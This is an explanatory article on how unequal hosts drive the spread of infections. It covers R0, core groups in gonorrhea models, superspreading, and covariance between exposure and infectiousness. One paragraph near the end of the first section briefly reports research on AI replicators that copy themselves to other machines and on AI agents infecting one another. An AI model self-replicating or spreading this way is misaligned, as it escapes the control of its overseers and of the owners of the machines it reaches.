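# Core groups, the 20/80 rule and superspreading: how unequal hosts shape the spread of infections and self-copying AI

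## Reproduction numbers, thresholds and what an average hides

In epidemiology, core groups, the 20/80 rule and superspreading describe inequality among the people, animals or machines that carry an infection. In many epidemics, a small share of the infected cause most of the new infections, and many of the rest infect nobody. A core group is a small set of hosts who both catch and pass on an infection far more than others do. The infection would die out without them. The term comes from models of gonorrhea. The 20/80 rule is the finding that the top 20% of hosts contribute at least 80% of an infection's potential to spread. Superspreading means that a few cases infect many others while most infect few or none. This inequality affects whether an infection can spread at all and where efforts to stop it are most effective.

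A host is a person, animal or computer that an infection or a program lives on and spreads from. Incidence is the number of new cases in a period such as a year, and prevalence is the share of the population that is infectious at a given time. When an epidemic holds steady, the number of infectious hosts equals the incidence multiplied by the average length of an infection. In their chapter *Modeling Gonorrhea in a Population with a Core Group*, the mathematicians Herbert Hethcote and James Yorke, who published a monograph on gonorrhea in 1984, put its incidence in the United States at about 2 million cases a year. If an infection lasted a month on average, about 167,000 people had gonorrhea at any one time, less than 1% of the 20 million Hethcote and Yorke took to be at risk.

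### Why the threshold is 1

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the number of new infections that one typical infected host causes in a population where every host is still susceptible (able to catch the infection). Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts (2010), in *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models*, compare each new infection to a birth. Infected hosts then form generations, and R0 is the factor by which their number changes from one generation to the next.

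If R0 is 2, one case leads to 2, those to 4, then 8, then 16, and the tenth generation has about a thousand cases. If R0 is 0.5, 16 cases lead to 8, then 4, 2 and 1, and the chain soon ends. At exactly 1, each generation is, on average, the same size as the last. So spread can take off only if R0 exceeds 1. An infection below that value can still do harm, because at an R0 of 0.9 a single imported case leads to a chain of ten cases on average, including itself. Even above 1, an outbreak is not certain, because the first case may happen to infect nobody.

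R0 is the average number of new cases that one case causes in a fully susceptible population. As Delamater, Street and colleagues point out in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* (2019), it does not measure speed or severity, and it is not a constant of the pathogen. It also depends on how often hosts meet. The usual figure for measles, 12 to 18, is based on American data from 1912–1928 and English and Welsh data from 1944–1979, but a 2017 review found feasible values from 3.7 to 203.3.

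Once an epidemic or a vaccination campaign is under way, some contacts are with hosts who cannot catch the infection. Epidemiologists then use the effective reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new infections per case in the current population. The epidemic grows while R is above 1 and shrinks while R is below 1. Vaccination lowers R but does not change R0, which is defined for a wholly susceptible population.

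### An infection that leaves no immunity

Gonorrhea suits a very simple model because it leaves no protective immunity, so patients can catch it again as soon as they are cured. *Background and Basic Concepts*, the opening chapter of Hethcote and Yorke's monograph, gives two more reasons. People who catch gonorrhea become infectious within a day or two, compared with about 12 days for measles, and its incidence varies by less than 10% with the seasons. A modeller can therefore leave out immunity, the delay before infectiousness and seasonal variation, and have hosts move back and forth between two states, susceptible and infected.

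Let I be the prevalence, so that 1 − I is the susceptible share of the population. Each infected host has λ contacts a day that are close enough to transmit the infection, and an infection lasts d days on average. Only contacts with susceptible hosts produce new infections, so prevalence rises at the rate λI(1 − I). Recoveries lower it at the rate I/d. In *A Simple Model for Gonorrhea Dynamics*, Hethcote and Yorke write the balance as

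dI/dt = λI(1 − I) − I/d.

The product λd is the contact number, c: how many others an infected host has contact close enough to infect while it is infectious. If all hosts are alike and all are susceptible, every one of those contacts produces an infection, and c equals R0. Prevalence stops changing when new infections balance recoveries. Setting the two terms equal, dividing by I and multiplying by d gives R0(1 − I) = 1, and therefore

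I = 1 − 1/R0.

An R0 of 1.1 gives a steady prevalence of 9%, an R0 of 2 gives 50%, and an R0 of 5 gives 80%. When R0 is below 1, the formula gives a negative value, and the only steady state is zero. When R0 is above 1, the infection spreads until so many contacts are with hosts who already have it that the average case causes exactly one more, though some cases still infect several people and others infect none. The average person with gonorrhea therefore has at least two partners while infected, one who gave them the infection and one who gets it from them.

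Hethcote and Yorke estimated R0 for the United States from the effects of a screening programme for women. The programme found about a tenth of all infections in women, which shortened the average infection by about 10%. Incidence in men fell roughly 20% below its expected level, and they assumed the same fall for women. Since prevalence is incidence times duration, it dropped to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of its earlier value. Putting both changes into the formula for steady prevalence gives

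1 − 1/(0.9 R0) = 0.72(1 − 1/R0),

and the solution is an R0 of 1.40. They called the estimate crude.

In the same model, R0 alone does not determine how fast an infection spreads. The prevalence of a new infection at first doubles every d × ln 2/(R0 − 1) days, where d is the average duration of infection in days. With an R0 of 1.40, prevalence takes 1.7 months to double if infections last a month and almost 21 months if they last a year.

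An R0 of 1.40 implies a steady-state prevalence of 29%, but the case counts imply less than 1%. This gap of more than thirtyfold is too large for poor reporting to explain. The more likely cause is the assumption that all hosts are alike. Hethcote and Yorke had warned that their one-group model could describe only people at high risk who transmit efficiently, and that it did not show how many such people there were. They attributed the gap to a small, very active core group in which prevalence is high.

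### Two ways in which hosts differ

A host's relative exposure, a, is how likely it is to catch the infection compared with a reference host. Its infectiousness, b, is the average number of reference hosts it would infect once infected. The two often go together, but they need not, and *Heterogeneity in and correlation between host transmissibility and susceptibility* (Tuschhoff and Kennedy, 2025) collects examples of both patterns. Someone who meets the public all day is more likely to catch an infection and has more people to give it to, while a hermit is unlikely to catch it or pass it on. But a front-line worker in an outbreak may meet the pathogen constantly yet infect few people, because supervisors watch for the first symptom and impose quarantine. Conversely, a person who resists infection well may have no symptoms when they do catch it, and keep infecting others without knowing.

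*Background and Basic Concepts* gives an estimate that men without symptoms make up about 5% of new gonorrhea cases in men but 60–80% of the men infected at any moment, and hence cause 60–80% of the transmissions from men. These men often don't seek treatment, so they stay infectious for longer, but the estimate doesn't imply that they are more likely to catch gonorrhea. Per encounter, women are more exposed than men but less infectious. An infectious man passes gonorrhea to a susceptible woman with a probability of about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with only 0.2 to 0.3 from an infectious woman to a susceptible man.

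### Who infects whom

To calculate R0 for unequal hosts, a modeller sorts them into groups and draws up a table of who infects whom, which epidemiologists call the next-generation matrix. Each entry is the number of new infections that one infected host of a given group causes in each group, while everyone is still susceptible. Here is an invented example with busy and quiet hosts:

| New infections among | Caused by one busy host | Caused by one quiet host |
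|---|---|---|
| Busy hosts | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Quiet hosts | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both groups | 2.5 | 1.5 |

If 16 quiet hosts start the outbreak, the next four generations number 24, 44, 86 and 171, and the growth factor per generation rises from 1.5 to 1.99. If 16 busy hosts start it, the next three generations number 40, 84 and 170, and the factor falls from 2.5 to 2.02. In both cases the factor settles at 2, by which time half of the newly infected hosts are busy and half are quiet.

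Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz (1990), in *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0*, defined R0 for unequal hosts as this long-run growth factor, which is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix. Their definition makes the word "typical" precise. In the example, the typical infected host is a random draw from the settled mix of infected hosts, which may be quite different from the mix in the whole population.

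They also showed why R0 cannot simply be the figure for whichever kind of host infects the most others. Their example is an infection that passes from people to an insect and back. If each infected person infects 10 mosquitoes and each infected mosquito infects 0.05 people, one human case leads to only 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 further human cases two generations later. The growth factor per generation is the square root of 0.5, about 0.71, so the infection dies out even though each infected person infects 10 mosquitoes.

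The entries in such a table depend partly on who meets whom. Under proportionate mixing, people divide their contacts among the groups according to each group's share of all contacts. *A Refined Model for Gonorrhea Dynamics*, another chapter by Hethcote and Yorke, illustrates this with sexual encounters, defined as one or more episodes of intercourse with a new partner. If one group accounts for 10% of all encounters and a second for 40%, everyone has 10% of their encounters with the first group and 40% with the second. The encounters that members of the first group have with the second make up 0.10 × 0.40, or 4%, of the total. Because all infected hosts spread their infections over the groups in the same proportions under this kind of mixing, the mix of infected hosts stops changing after one generation.

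Under assortative mixing, hosts mostly contact hosts like themselves. Mixing in the invented table is somewhat assortative, because busy hosts cause 60% of their infections among other busy hosts, while quiet hosts cause only a third of theirs among busy hosts. This is why the growth factor took several generations to settle.

### Which average?

When hosts are unequal, averaging over all of them can give the wrong R0. Suppose busy hosts make up a third of the population in the example. A host picked at random would then infect 1.83 others on average, but the true R0 is 2. This difference matters near the threshold of 1. If some measure cut every entry in the table by 48%, the average host would infect 0.95 others and the outbreak would seem to be over, but R0 would be 1.04 and the infection would still be growing.

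Researchers have not agreed on how to calculate the average. Some multiply the average exposure by the average infectiousness, which in effect assumes that every host is equally likely to be the first case. Others multiply each host's exposure by its own infectiousness and average the results, which gives more weight to the hosts most likely to catch the infection. Tuschhoff and Kennedy reviewed 11 models that combine differences in exposure with differences in infectiousness. When comparing populations, four held the average exposure and the average infectiousness fixed, and five held the average of the products fixed.

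Tuschhoff and Kennedy simulated outbreaks among 1,000 hosts and calculated R0 by multiplying the hosts' average exposure by their average infectiousness. Even when this R0 was below 1, major epidemics were frequent if the most exposed hosts were also the most infectious. R0 calculated this way is therefore not a reliable threshold when hosts differ, and predicting whether an infection will spread requires a different average.

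The question also arises for computers, which host malicious programs and could host AI replicators. These are AI systems that copy themselves to other machines and run there without human help. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) considers two scenarios, one in which people release them and one in which they spread on their own initiative. A similar inequality has already appeared among AI agents that infect one another. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), 53% of 318 infected agents infected no others, while the 20% that infected the most caused 69% of the transmissions.

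## The core group: how a small minority keeps gonorrhea going

In the early 1970s, American health officials treated gonorrhea as a problem of the whole population. Reported cases tripled between 1965 and 1975. Officials blamed the rise on the many women who had the infection without symptoms, and in 1972 they began a programme to test as many women as possible. From 1974 on, the programme carried out more than 8 million tests a year, and 4–5% were positive.

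After 1975, reported gonorrhea cases levelled off at about a million a year, roughly half of the estimated true number. The reservoir of untreated women helps explain why gonorrhea persisted, but not why cases stopped rising when under 1% of the people at risk were infected. In *Dynamics and control of the transmission of gonorrhea*, Yorke, Hethcote and Nold (1978) proposed that the limit came from a small, sexually very active core. Wiesner and Cates, who had both directed the national programme against sexually transmitted diseases, called this idea a major factor in the revision of the national strategy against gonorrhea in their *Foreword* to Hethcote and Yorke's monograph.

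### Something has to saturate

Epidemiologists call it saturation when an infection spreads more slowly because more contacts are with hosts who cannot catch it. In measles, mumps and polio, saturation comes from immunity after infection or vaccination.

Immunity does not slow gonorrhea in this way. Patients do make antibodies against the bacterium, but according to *Background and Basic Concepts*, researchers had found no link between these antibodies and protection. Even patients whose antibodies could kill the bacteria caught gonorrhea again. One possible reason is that the bacterium has about a thousand identifiable strains, which differ in the hairs they use to attach to the body. A contact that could transmit gonorrhea therefore fails to cause a new infection only if the partner already has it, an effect Hethcote and Yorke call preemption.

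If everyone had the same habits, preemption could not have been holding gonorrhea back. With under 1% of people infected, fewer than one contact in a hundred would have been wasted on someone already infected. If so small a loss can stop an infection from growing, its R0 is about 1.01. The screening programme would easily have pushed such an R0 below 1, and gonorrhea would have died out, but it did not.

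So preemption must occur in some part of the population where infection is much more common. In *Modeling Gonorrhea in a Population with a Core Group*, Hethcote and Yorke define the core as all groups with a prevalence of at least 20%, combined. Such a core can be small. If it contains half of the 167,000 people who have gonorrhea at any one time, and its prevalence is 20%, it has about 417,000 members, or 2% of the people at risk.

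Suppose that doctors could cure everyone in the core at once and make them permanently immune. Outside the core, prevalence is steady at 1% or less, even though the core keeps adding cases. Each case there must therefore lead to fewer than one other outside the core on average, or the number of cases would grow. Curing the core would barely change that average, because so few contacts outside it are with people who are already infected. Without new infections from the core, the remaining chains of infection would die out. Hethcote and Yorke concluded that the core causes every case of gonorrhea, either directly or through a chain of other people.

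This argument works by elimination, so it depends on a complete list of the things that could limit the spread. Hethcote and Yorke wrote only that preemption "seems to be" the sole candidate. If people took more care or clinics worked harder to trace partners as cases rose, that could also hold the number steady, and no group would need a prevalence of 20%. But the argument does predict that groups with such a high prevalence exist, which fieldwork can check.

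### A model with two groups

Hethcote and Yorke built a model to work out how much a small core could matter. It has one core member for every 50 other people. Core members have a new partner every 5 days, and everyone else has one every 50 days. Infections last 25 days in both groups. For simplicity, the model assumes that every encounter between an infectious and susceptible person transmits the infection. The contact number is therefore 25/5 = 5 for core members and 25/50 = 0.5 for everyone else.

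Mixing is proportionate, meaning that people meet partners in proportion to how many encounters those partners have. Each core member has 10 times as many encounters as anyone else, and there are 50 other people for each core member, so the core makes up 10/(10 + 50), or one sixth, of the participants in all encounters. One encounter in 36 is therefore between two core members, 10 in 36 are between a core member and someone else, and 25 in 36 involve no core member.

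Let h be the chance that a new partner is infectious. In a group with contact number c and prevalence I, new infections balance recoveries when

c h (1 − I) = I, so that I = c h/(1 + c h).

One new partner in six is a core member, so h itself equals one sixth of the core's prevalence plus five sixths of the prevalence among everyone else. Putting the two contact numbers into these equations gives

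2.5h² + 3h − 0.25 = 0,

and the positive solution is h = 0.078. The remaining results follow from it:

| | Core | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 2% | 98% |
| Days between new partners | 5 | 50 |
| Contact number | 5 | 0.5 |
| Share of encounters | 17% | 83% |
| Prevalence at the steady state | 28% | 3.8% |
| Share of new cases | 13% | 87% |
| Share of infections caused | 60% | 40% |

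The model's R0 is 1.25, so the infection persists. At the steady state, about 92% of new partners are susceptible. An infected core member passes gonorrhea to 4.6 people on average, and any other infected person passes it to 0.46. Core members are only 13% of cases, so the average over all cases is exactly 1.

In the model, each core member causes 75 times as many infections as another person. A rough estimate would be 100 times, because core members are 10 times as likely to catch gonorrhea and have 10 times as many chances to pass it on. The model's figure is lower because of saturation, as 28% of the core is already infected at any moment and cannot catch it again.

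If the whole core were immune in this model too, an infected person outside it would have 0.5 contacts, of which five sixths, or 0.42, would be with people who could still catch gonorrhea. A hundred cases would then lead to 42 more, then 17, 7, 3 and 1.

The numbers in the model are illustrative and do not match those of the United States. The model produces 0.62 cases per person per year, whereas the American figure is 0.1 (2 million cases among 20 million people). To match the American figures using the same equations, with half of the infected people in a core where prevalence is 20%, the contact number in the core would have to be almost 60 times that of everyone else, so a tenfold difference is not enough. The required difference in activity would be smaller if infections lasted longer in the core or if core members tended to choose each other as partners. In the *Preface* to their monograph,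 Hethcote and Yorke warn that quantitative predictions from such models are always uncertain. They put more trust in comparisons between control methods, which often give the same result over a broad range of assumptions.

### Looking for the core in clinics and neighbourhoods

In the two-group model, core members catch gonorrhea about four times a year and everyone else about once every two years, so repeated infection is an obvious sign of core membership. In *Repeated gonorrhea*, Brooks, Darrow and Day (1978) reviewed the records of 7,347 patients seen at a clinic in one year and found 492 with repeated infections. These patients made up 6.7% of the clinic's patients and 0.06% of the county's population, but they had 29.4% of the clinic's gonorrhea cases and 21.6% of those reported in the county. Some of this concentration follows from the definition, since anyone with repeated infections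 has at least two cases.

In the same study, however, patients with repeated infections did not have significantly more partners than other patients, and they less often had sex while they had symptoms. One possible explanation is that the comparison group also consisted of clinic patients, who may have been unusually sexually active themselves. Another is that who a person's partners are matters more than how many they have. Someone with three new partners from a group with 20% prevalence would have 0.6 infected partners on average, while someone with ten from a group with 1% prevalence would have only 0.1. The patients with repeated infections tended to be younger and to live in poorer areas, which is consistent with the second explanation but does not prove it.

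Repeated infection was also common in San Francisco. *An Investigation of Geographic Clustering of Repeat Cases of Gonorrhea* (Ellen, Hessol and colleagues, 1997) examined cases there from 1989 to 1993 among people aged 14 to 35. There were 8,613 reported cases among males and 3,893 among females. The proportion with repeat infection was 17% for males and 19% for females. These figures cover five years, so they are not directly comparable with the single-year figures from one clinic.

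In a 1983 study that Hethcote and Yorke cite at length, Richard Rothenberg looked for the core group by mapping the cases reported from 1975 to 1980 in New York State outside New York City. Cases were concentrated in city centres and became less common with distance from them. The risk in the central areas was 19.8 times the state's background rate for men and 15.9 times for women, and in some census tracts it was up to 40 times the background rate. Prevalence in some areas seemed to approach 20%, the level the models required. Interviews with patients about their partners suggested that sexual contacts clustered in the same way.

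A map of cases doesn't by itself show where transmission is sustained. *Geographic identification of high gonorrhea transmission areas in Baltimore, Maryland* (2005) argues that many geographic studies don't account for the racial and ethnic make-up of neighbourhoods. These studies may therefore find the broad sexual networks of a population with high rates of infection but miss the smaller networks within it where most transmission occurs.

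Hethcote and Yorke also collected figures for particular groups. A study of a small community attributed 27% of its gonorrhea infections to 3% of the population. Among women who sold sex, the infection rate was 27% in one city and 20% among those arrested by police in Atlanta. These two rates show that groups with the required prevalence existed. Hethcote and Yorke suggested that the rates were high partly because of frequent, anonymous contacts and partly because of social and legal obstacles to medical care.

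Rothenberg and Potterat (1988), in *Temporal and social aspects of gonorrhea transmission*, measured the opportunity to pass on the infection in Colorado Springs. For each partner a patient named, they counted the days between the pair's last sexual contact and the partner's treatment, then added up these days for each patient and each social group. One group, black heterosexual men who served in the military and lived in the core areas, accounted for 27% of the total. Rothenberg and Potterat concluded that their findings confirmed the core theory.

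But their measure counts days when transmission was possible, and some of those days will have led to no infection. They also found that groups who chose most of their partners from outside their own group had 4.5 times the rate of potentially infectious days of groups who chose mostly from within. Members of a core in Colorado Springs would therefore have had many contacts with people outside it, as they do in the two-group model.

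### What counts as a core?

Researchers have identified core members by high prevalence, repeated infection, home address and number of partners. These criteria may pick out different people. The patients studied by Brooks and colleagues would belong to a core defined by repeated infection, but many might not belong to one defined by number of partners.

Defining the core by prevalence can also be criticized as circular. If the core consists of the groups in which at least 20% of people are infected, then infection is common in the core by definition. Researchers can still find out whether such groups exist, how large they are, and whether the infection would die out without them.

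Lietman, Deiner and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying a sufficient core group for trachoma transmission*, avoid the circularity by defining a core as any set of people whose removal from transmission would be enough to make the infection disappear from the whole community. They applied this definition to trachoma, an eye disease caused by certain strains of chlamydia, using a model fitted to a large trial in Ethiopia. In that model, a child with trachoma infects 1.39 children and 1.48 adults on average, while an adult infects 0.67 children and 0.28 adults. The smallest core consists of 64% of the children and no adults, which is 32% of everyone if children are half of the population.

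Finding this smallest core requires full knowledge of who infects whom, which health programmes rarely have. Lietman and colleagues also tried a method that needs only the steady prevalence in each group. At steady prevalence, each case causes one new infection on average, because people who are already infected cannot be infected again. If a programme permanently took out of transmission a share of each group equal to its prevalence, the infection could not sustain itself among the rest. In the trachoma model, this method gives a core of 48% of the population, one and a half times the size of the smallest one. The method works only if infected people are at least as likely as others to take part in future transmission. Gonorrhea meets this condition, but an infection that leaves strong immunity would not. High prevalence can therefore be a legitimate way to find a core, though the result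 will usually be larger than necessary.

Defining a core as a group whose removal would end the infection has a drawback, because every infection that can spread then has a core, even if all hosts are alike. In a uniform population with an R0 of 1.25, removing any 20% of people would end the infection. In Hethcote and Yorke's two-group model, which has the same R0, removing 30% of the core, or 0.6% of the population, is enough. The important claim about gonorrhea is therefore that removing a very small set of people would end it.

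Removing everyone outside the core would end the infection in that model as well. An infected core member has 5 contacts, but only a sixth of them, or 0.83, are with other core members, which is too few to keep the infection going. Gonorrhea persists partly because people outside the core catch it from one core member and pass it to another. The two approaches differ in how many people must be removed, and a programme that removed only people outside the core would have to remove 60% of them.

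This result conflicts with another common definition of a core group. *The Role of Compensatory Mutations in the Emergence of Drug Resistance*, which models drug-resistant gonorrhea, describes core groups as parts of the population in which a disease can persist even if it cannot persist in the rest. The core in the two-group model would meet this definition only if its members replaced their outside partners with partners from within the core. Each case would then have 5 contacts within the core, and the infection would persist there easily.

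People also move in and out of the core. R. K. St. John and J. W. Curran of the Centers for Disease Control, whom Hethcote and Yorke quote, regarded patients with repeated infections within three to six months as clearly part of it, but added that membership "constantly changes" as people's sexual behaviour changes. The two-group model leaves out this movement. People who join the core will often be uninfected, which lowers its prevalence, and some who leave will take the infection with them. The thought experiment must therefore cover future members too, because if doctors immunized only the present core, newcomers could gradually rebuild it.

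### Could gonorrhea hold steady without a core?

Some models of gonorrhea contain no core and still settle at a steady prevalence. Yang, Zhang and Teng (2026), in *The influence of sexual structure and dual incubation delays on spreading dynamics*, divide the population by sex and not by level of activity. They prove that when R0 is above 1, the infection persists and there is exactly one steady state with infection present. But in their model people who recover are immune for a time, which limits the spread in a way that Hethcote and Yorke had ruled out. The two models therefore differ in their biological assumptions as well as in whether they include a core. If gonorrhea leaves even temporary immunity, the first premise of the saturation argument is false.

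Yang and colleagues also describe an earlier model of a population in northern Kenya, which divided people into married men, married women, single men and single women, and assumed no immunity. Gonorrhea could not persist in this model, so the modelers concluded that a core group, or some other factor missing from the model, must be keeping the infection going. This is only indirect evidence for a core group, because another missing factor could also explain the result.

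Modellers now often represent individual partnerships. *The Influence of Epidemiologic Context on the Success of Partner Notification Programs* (Rönn, Chesson and colleagues, 2025) does this for gonorrhea among men who have sex with men. Such models don't need a boundary between the core and everyone else. *A dynamic power-law sexual network model of gonorrhoea outbreaks* (Whittles, White and Didelot, 2019) uses a British survey in which 15.4% of men who have sex with men reported no partners in the past year. Among the rest, the number of men who reported n partners was roughly proportional to n to the power −1.81. For every 1,000 men with one partner, this formula gives about 285 with two and 15 with ten. The number of men falls smoothly as the number of partners rises, with no gap to mark where a core begins.

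Whittles and colleagues then simulated gonorrhea outbreaks among 10,000 men in three kinds of network. In the first, every man was connected to every other. In the second, men had very unequal numbers of partners and the partnerships never changed. The third had the same kind of inequality, but partnerships formed and ended over time. The researchers adjusted all three to produce outbreaks of a realistic size, and in each, a case caused about 1.2 others on average.

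The uniform network could reproduce the size of an outbreak without any core, but it needed 44.6% of infections to be without symptoms, compared with 29.5% in the network with changing partnerships. The plausible ranges overlap widely, so this difference is weak evidence against the uniform network. The simulations also don't test the saturation argument. They cover the first year of outbreaks, when each case was still causing more than one other, while the 1970s argument was about what holds gonorrhea steady over the long run.

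The two unequal networks differed in how many partners a man needed to infect more than one other man on average. He needed more than 90 a year when partnerships never changed, but only three a year when partnerships formed and ended. In the second case, the risk of catching gonorrhea stopped rising at about five partners a year. Whittles and colleagues concluded that models with fixed partnerships probably exaggerate the importance of the most active men.

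## Why variation between hosts raises R0

In Hethcote and Yorke's two-group model of gonorrhea, a person picked at random would, if infected, have enough contact to infect an average of 0.59 others. Gonorrhea persists in the model because R0 is 1.25; it would die out if R0 were 0.59. R0 is higher because the people who catch gonorrhea are not a random sample of the population.

### From the average host to the typical case

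*Modeling Gonorrhea in a Population with a Core Group* uses a contact number of 5 for core members and 0.5 for everyone else, with 50 people outside the core for each core member. Those 51 people have 30 contacts in total, an average of 0.59 each.

Core members have a sixth of all contacts, so under proportionate mixing they also have a sixth of new infections, although only one person in 51 belongs to the core. The average contact number of newly infected people is therefore

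(1/6 × 5) + (5/6 × 0.5) = 1.25.

The next generation of cases has the same mix of core members and others, so R0 is 1.25. Core members account for 0.83 of that, or two thirds. Saturation lowers their share to 60% at the steady state.

If 100 people picked at random brought gonorrhea into this population, the next four generations would number 59, 74, 92 and 115. The outbreak shrinks at first, because most of the first cases are outside the core, and then grows by a quarter in each generation. *Heterogeneity matters*, a simulation study of epidemics on networks, defines R0 as an average over all possible first cases, weighted equally. On that definition, more variation in the number of contacts does not change R0. But this average covers only the first step, from 100 to 59, so it cannot show whether the infection will keep spreading.

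The same reasoning works for any mix of contact numbers. If each host's chance of catching the infection is proportional to its contact number, c, the average over new cases must give each host a weight of c. That means adding up c × c over all hosts and dividing by the sum of c:

R0 = mean(c²)/mean(c).

The variance of c is the mean of its squares minus the square of its mean, so mean(c²) equals mean(c)² plus the variance. Dividing by the mean gives

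R0 = mean(c) + variance(c)/mean(c) = mean(c) × (1 + CV²).

Here CV² is the squared coefficient of variation, the variance divided by the square of the mean. It is 0 when all hosts are alike and rises as they differ more. In the gonorrhea model CV² is 1.125, so R0 is 0.588 × (1 + 1.125), which is again 1.25. With the same average number of contacts, gonorrhea would persist at any CV² above 0.7. Since CV² is never negative, variation in contact numbers can raise this R0 but not lower it if the mean stays the same.

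*A Refined Model for Gonorrhea Dynamics* proves that the weighted average is a threshold for any number of groups. Under proportionate mixing, the columns of the next-generation matrix are proportional to one another, so its only nonzero eigenvalue is the weighted average. The infection dies out in every group if the average is below 1, and if it is above 1, prevalence in each group settles at a positive level that doesn't depend on how many people were infected at the start.

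### Partners and mosquito bites

May and Anderson (1988), in *The transmission dynamics of human immunodeficiency virus (HIV)*, applied the same formula to HIV. They divided a population of gay men into groups by how many new partners they had in a year. A man with 20 new partners a year has twice as many chances as a man with 10 to catch HIV, and twice as many to pass it on. The effective number of partners is therefore the mean of the squared number of partners divided by the mean number of partners. R0 is this effective number multiplied by the probability of infecting a partner and by the average duration of infectiousness.

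A full simulation of such a model was hard to run at the time and, according to *Urban Maths World AIDS Day 2018*, from the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, needed the mainframe computer at Imperial College. The formula gives the early growth of the epidemic from only the transmission probability, the duration, and the mean and variance of the number of partners.

Surveys in London and San Francisco had found averages of 10 to 11 partners a year, and the standard deviation in such surveys was typically larger than the mean, so the correction raised the effective number to more than 20. In a simpler model without groups, May and Anderson had matched the observed growth of the epidemic with 10 partners a year and a 10% chance of infecting each one. With an effective number of 20, a 5% chance would produce the same growth. A model that ignores variation can therefore fit the growth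 of an epidemic while overestimating the chance of transmission by a factor of two.

The formula counts partners, not sexual acts, which is reasonable if the chance of infecting a partner depends little on how often a couple have sex. May and Anderson cited a study of 80 couples in which one spouse had caught HIV from a blood transfusion. One wife caught it after a single sexual contact, while 11 of the 55 wives and 5 of the 25 husbands stayed uninfected after more than 200 contacts. But only 12 spouses caught HIV, so the study could not rule out a moderate effect of frequency.

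A mosquito bite can pass malaria from mosquito to person or from person to mosquito. Christopher Dye and Günther Hasibeder showed in 1986 that R0 for malaria is higher if mosquitoes bite some people more than others. Someone who gets three times the average number of bites is three times as likely to catch malaria and, once infected, infects three times as many mosquitoes. The number of human cases that one human case leads to, through mosquitoes, is therefore 1 + CV² times what it would be if everyone were bitten equally often, where CV is the coefficient of variation in bites per person.

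Because Diekmann and colleagues count infected mosquitoes as a separate generation, their R0 rises only by a factor of the square root of 1 + CV². A CV² of 3 would quadruple the number of human cases per human case but only double this R0. Both figures cross 1 at the same point, so either can be used to tell whether malaria can spread.

Infections that pass only between men and women also take two steps to return to the same sex. Suppose that every contact transmits the infection, that every woman has one new partner while infectious, and that men also have one on average but with a CV² of 3. The effective number of partners is 1 for women and 4 for men. By the method of Diekmann and colleagues, R0 is the square root of 1 × 4, which is 2, twice what it would be if every man had one partner.

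### When exposure and infectiousness come apart

The mean-and-variance formula uses one number, c, for both exposure and infectiousness, which can give the wrong R0 even in a simple model of gonorrhea. If core members recovered in half the time, their contact number would fall to 2.5, but they would still meet new partners as often and would still catch one in six new infections. R0 would be (1/6 × 2.5) + (5/6 × 0.5) = 0.83. With contact numbers of 2.5 and 0.5, the formula would give 0.68 because c no longer measures exposure.

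Diekmann and colleagues gave a more general result, which applies whenever the mix of newly infected hosts does not depend on who infected them. A host with infectiousness b would infect b others in a population made up of reference hosts, and b × mean(a) in the actual population, where a is relative exposure. These new infections fall on hosts in proportion to their exposure, so the average infectiousness of the new cases is mean(a × b)/mean(a). Multiplying this by mean(a) gives

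R0 = mean(a × b) = mean(a) × mean(b) + covariance(a, b).

The covariance is positive if more exposed hosts tend to be more infectious, and negative if they tend to be less infectious. In the original gonorrhea model, if the reference host has an average number of contacts, mean(a) is 1, mean(b) is 0.59 and the covariance is 0.66, so the product of the means plus the covariance is 1.25.

In this invented population, half the hosts have an exposure of 1.5 and the rest have an exposure of 0.5. The average infectiousness is 0.9 in every row.

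| Average infectiousness of the more exposed half | Average infectiousness of the less exposed half | Covariance | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | −0.25 | 0.65 |

The infection can take off only in the first row. In the middle row, hosts within each half could differ greatly in infectiousness without changing R0, as long as the average in each half stayed at 0.9. Multiplying average exposure by average infectiousness gives 0.9 in all three rows, which explains why Tuschhoff and Kennedy's simulations produced major epidemics when R0 calculated this way was below 1.

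Contacts are mutual, so people who have more of them are usually more likely both to catch an infection and to pass it on. Studies that leave out a difference between people therefore tend to underestimate R0. *Individual and neighborhood based socioeconomic factors relevant for contact behaviour* divides contact data by age and social position, and treats all groups as equally susceptible and infectious. The researchers expected each added division to raise the estimated R0.

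Cattle move from seller to buyer, so a farm that buys from many others is more exposed and a farm that sells to many others is more infectious, but these need not be the same farms. In *Epidemiological implications of the contact network structure for cattle farms*, Woolhouse, Shaw and colleagues (2005) found no statistically significant correlation between the number of farms a Scottish farm bought from and the number it sold to. They concluded that the farms' very unequal numbers of contacts did not increase R0.

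Swiss cattle farms, by contrast, tend to send out more animals if they take in more. *Amplification of the basic reproduction number in cattle farm networks* (Vidondo, 2018) reports that the correlation between incoming and outgoing movements in 2015 was 0.64 when movements were weighted by the number of animals, and 0.25 when they were not. One possible reason is that specialized farms rear young cattle and then send them back or sell them on. Some markets instead take in many cattle but send few on to other holdings, probably because most of the animals go to slaughter.

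These are rank correlations, but R0 depends on the covariance, which a few very large farms can dominate. On the Swiss farms, the link between incoming and outgoing movements was clearest among those that moved more than 100 animals a year. A weak rank correlation across all farms could therefore hide a strong effect on R0. The size of the effect can also vary for the same country's farms. Volkova, Howey and colleagues, in *Potential for transmission of infections in networks of cattle farms* (2010), found that it depended on how they defined and weighted contacts. They noted that variances and covariances can change over time even when average contact rates barely do.

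### What the formula assumes

The covariance formula is exact only if the chance that one host infects another is the product of the first host's infectiousness and the second host's exposure. May and Anderson made such an assumption about other sexually transmitted diseases, which can cause ulcers and may make HIV easier to transmit. In their model, such a disease multiplies the chance of HIV transmission by some factor if one partner has it, and by the square of that factor if both do. If ulcers in both partners raised the chance no more than ulcers in one, the effects would not multiply, and the formula would no longer be exact.

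The formula also fails if hosts prefer certain partners, because the mix of new cases then depends on who infected them.

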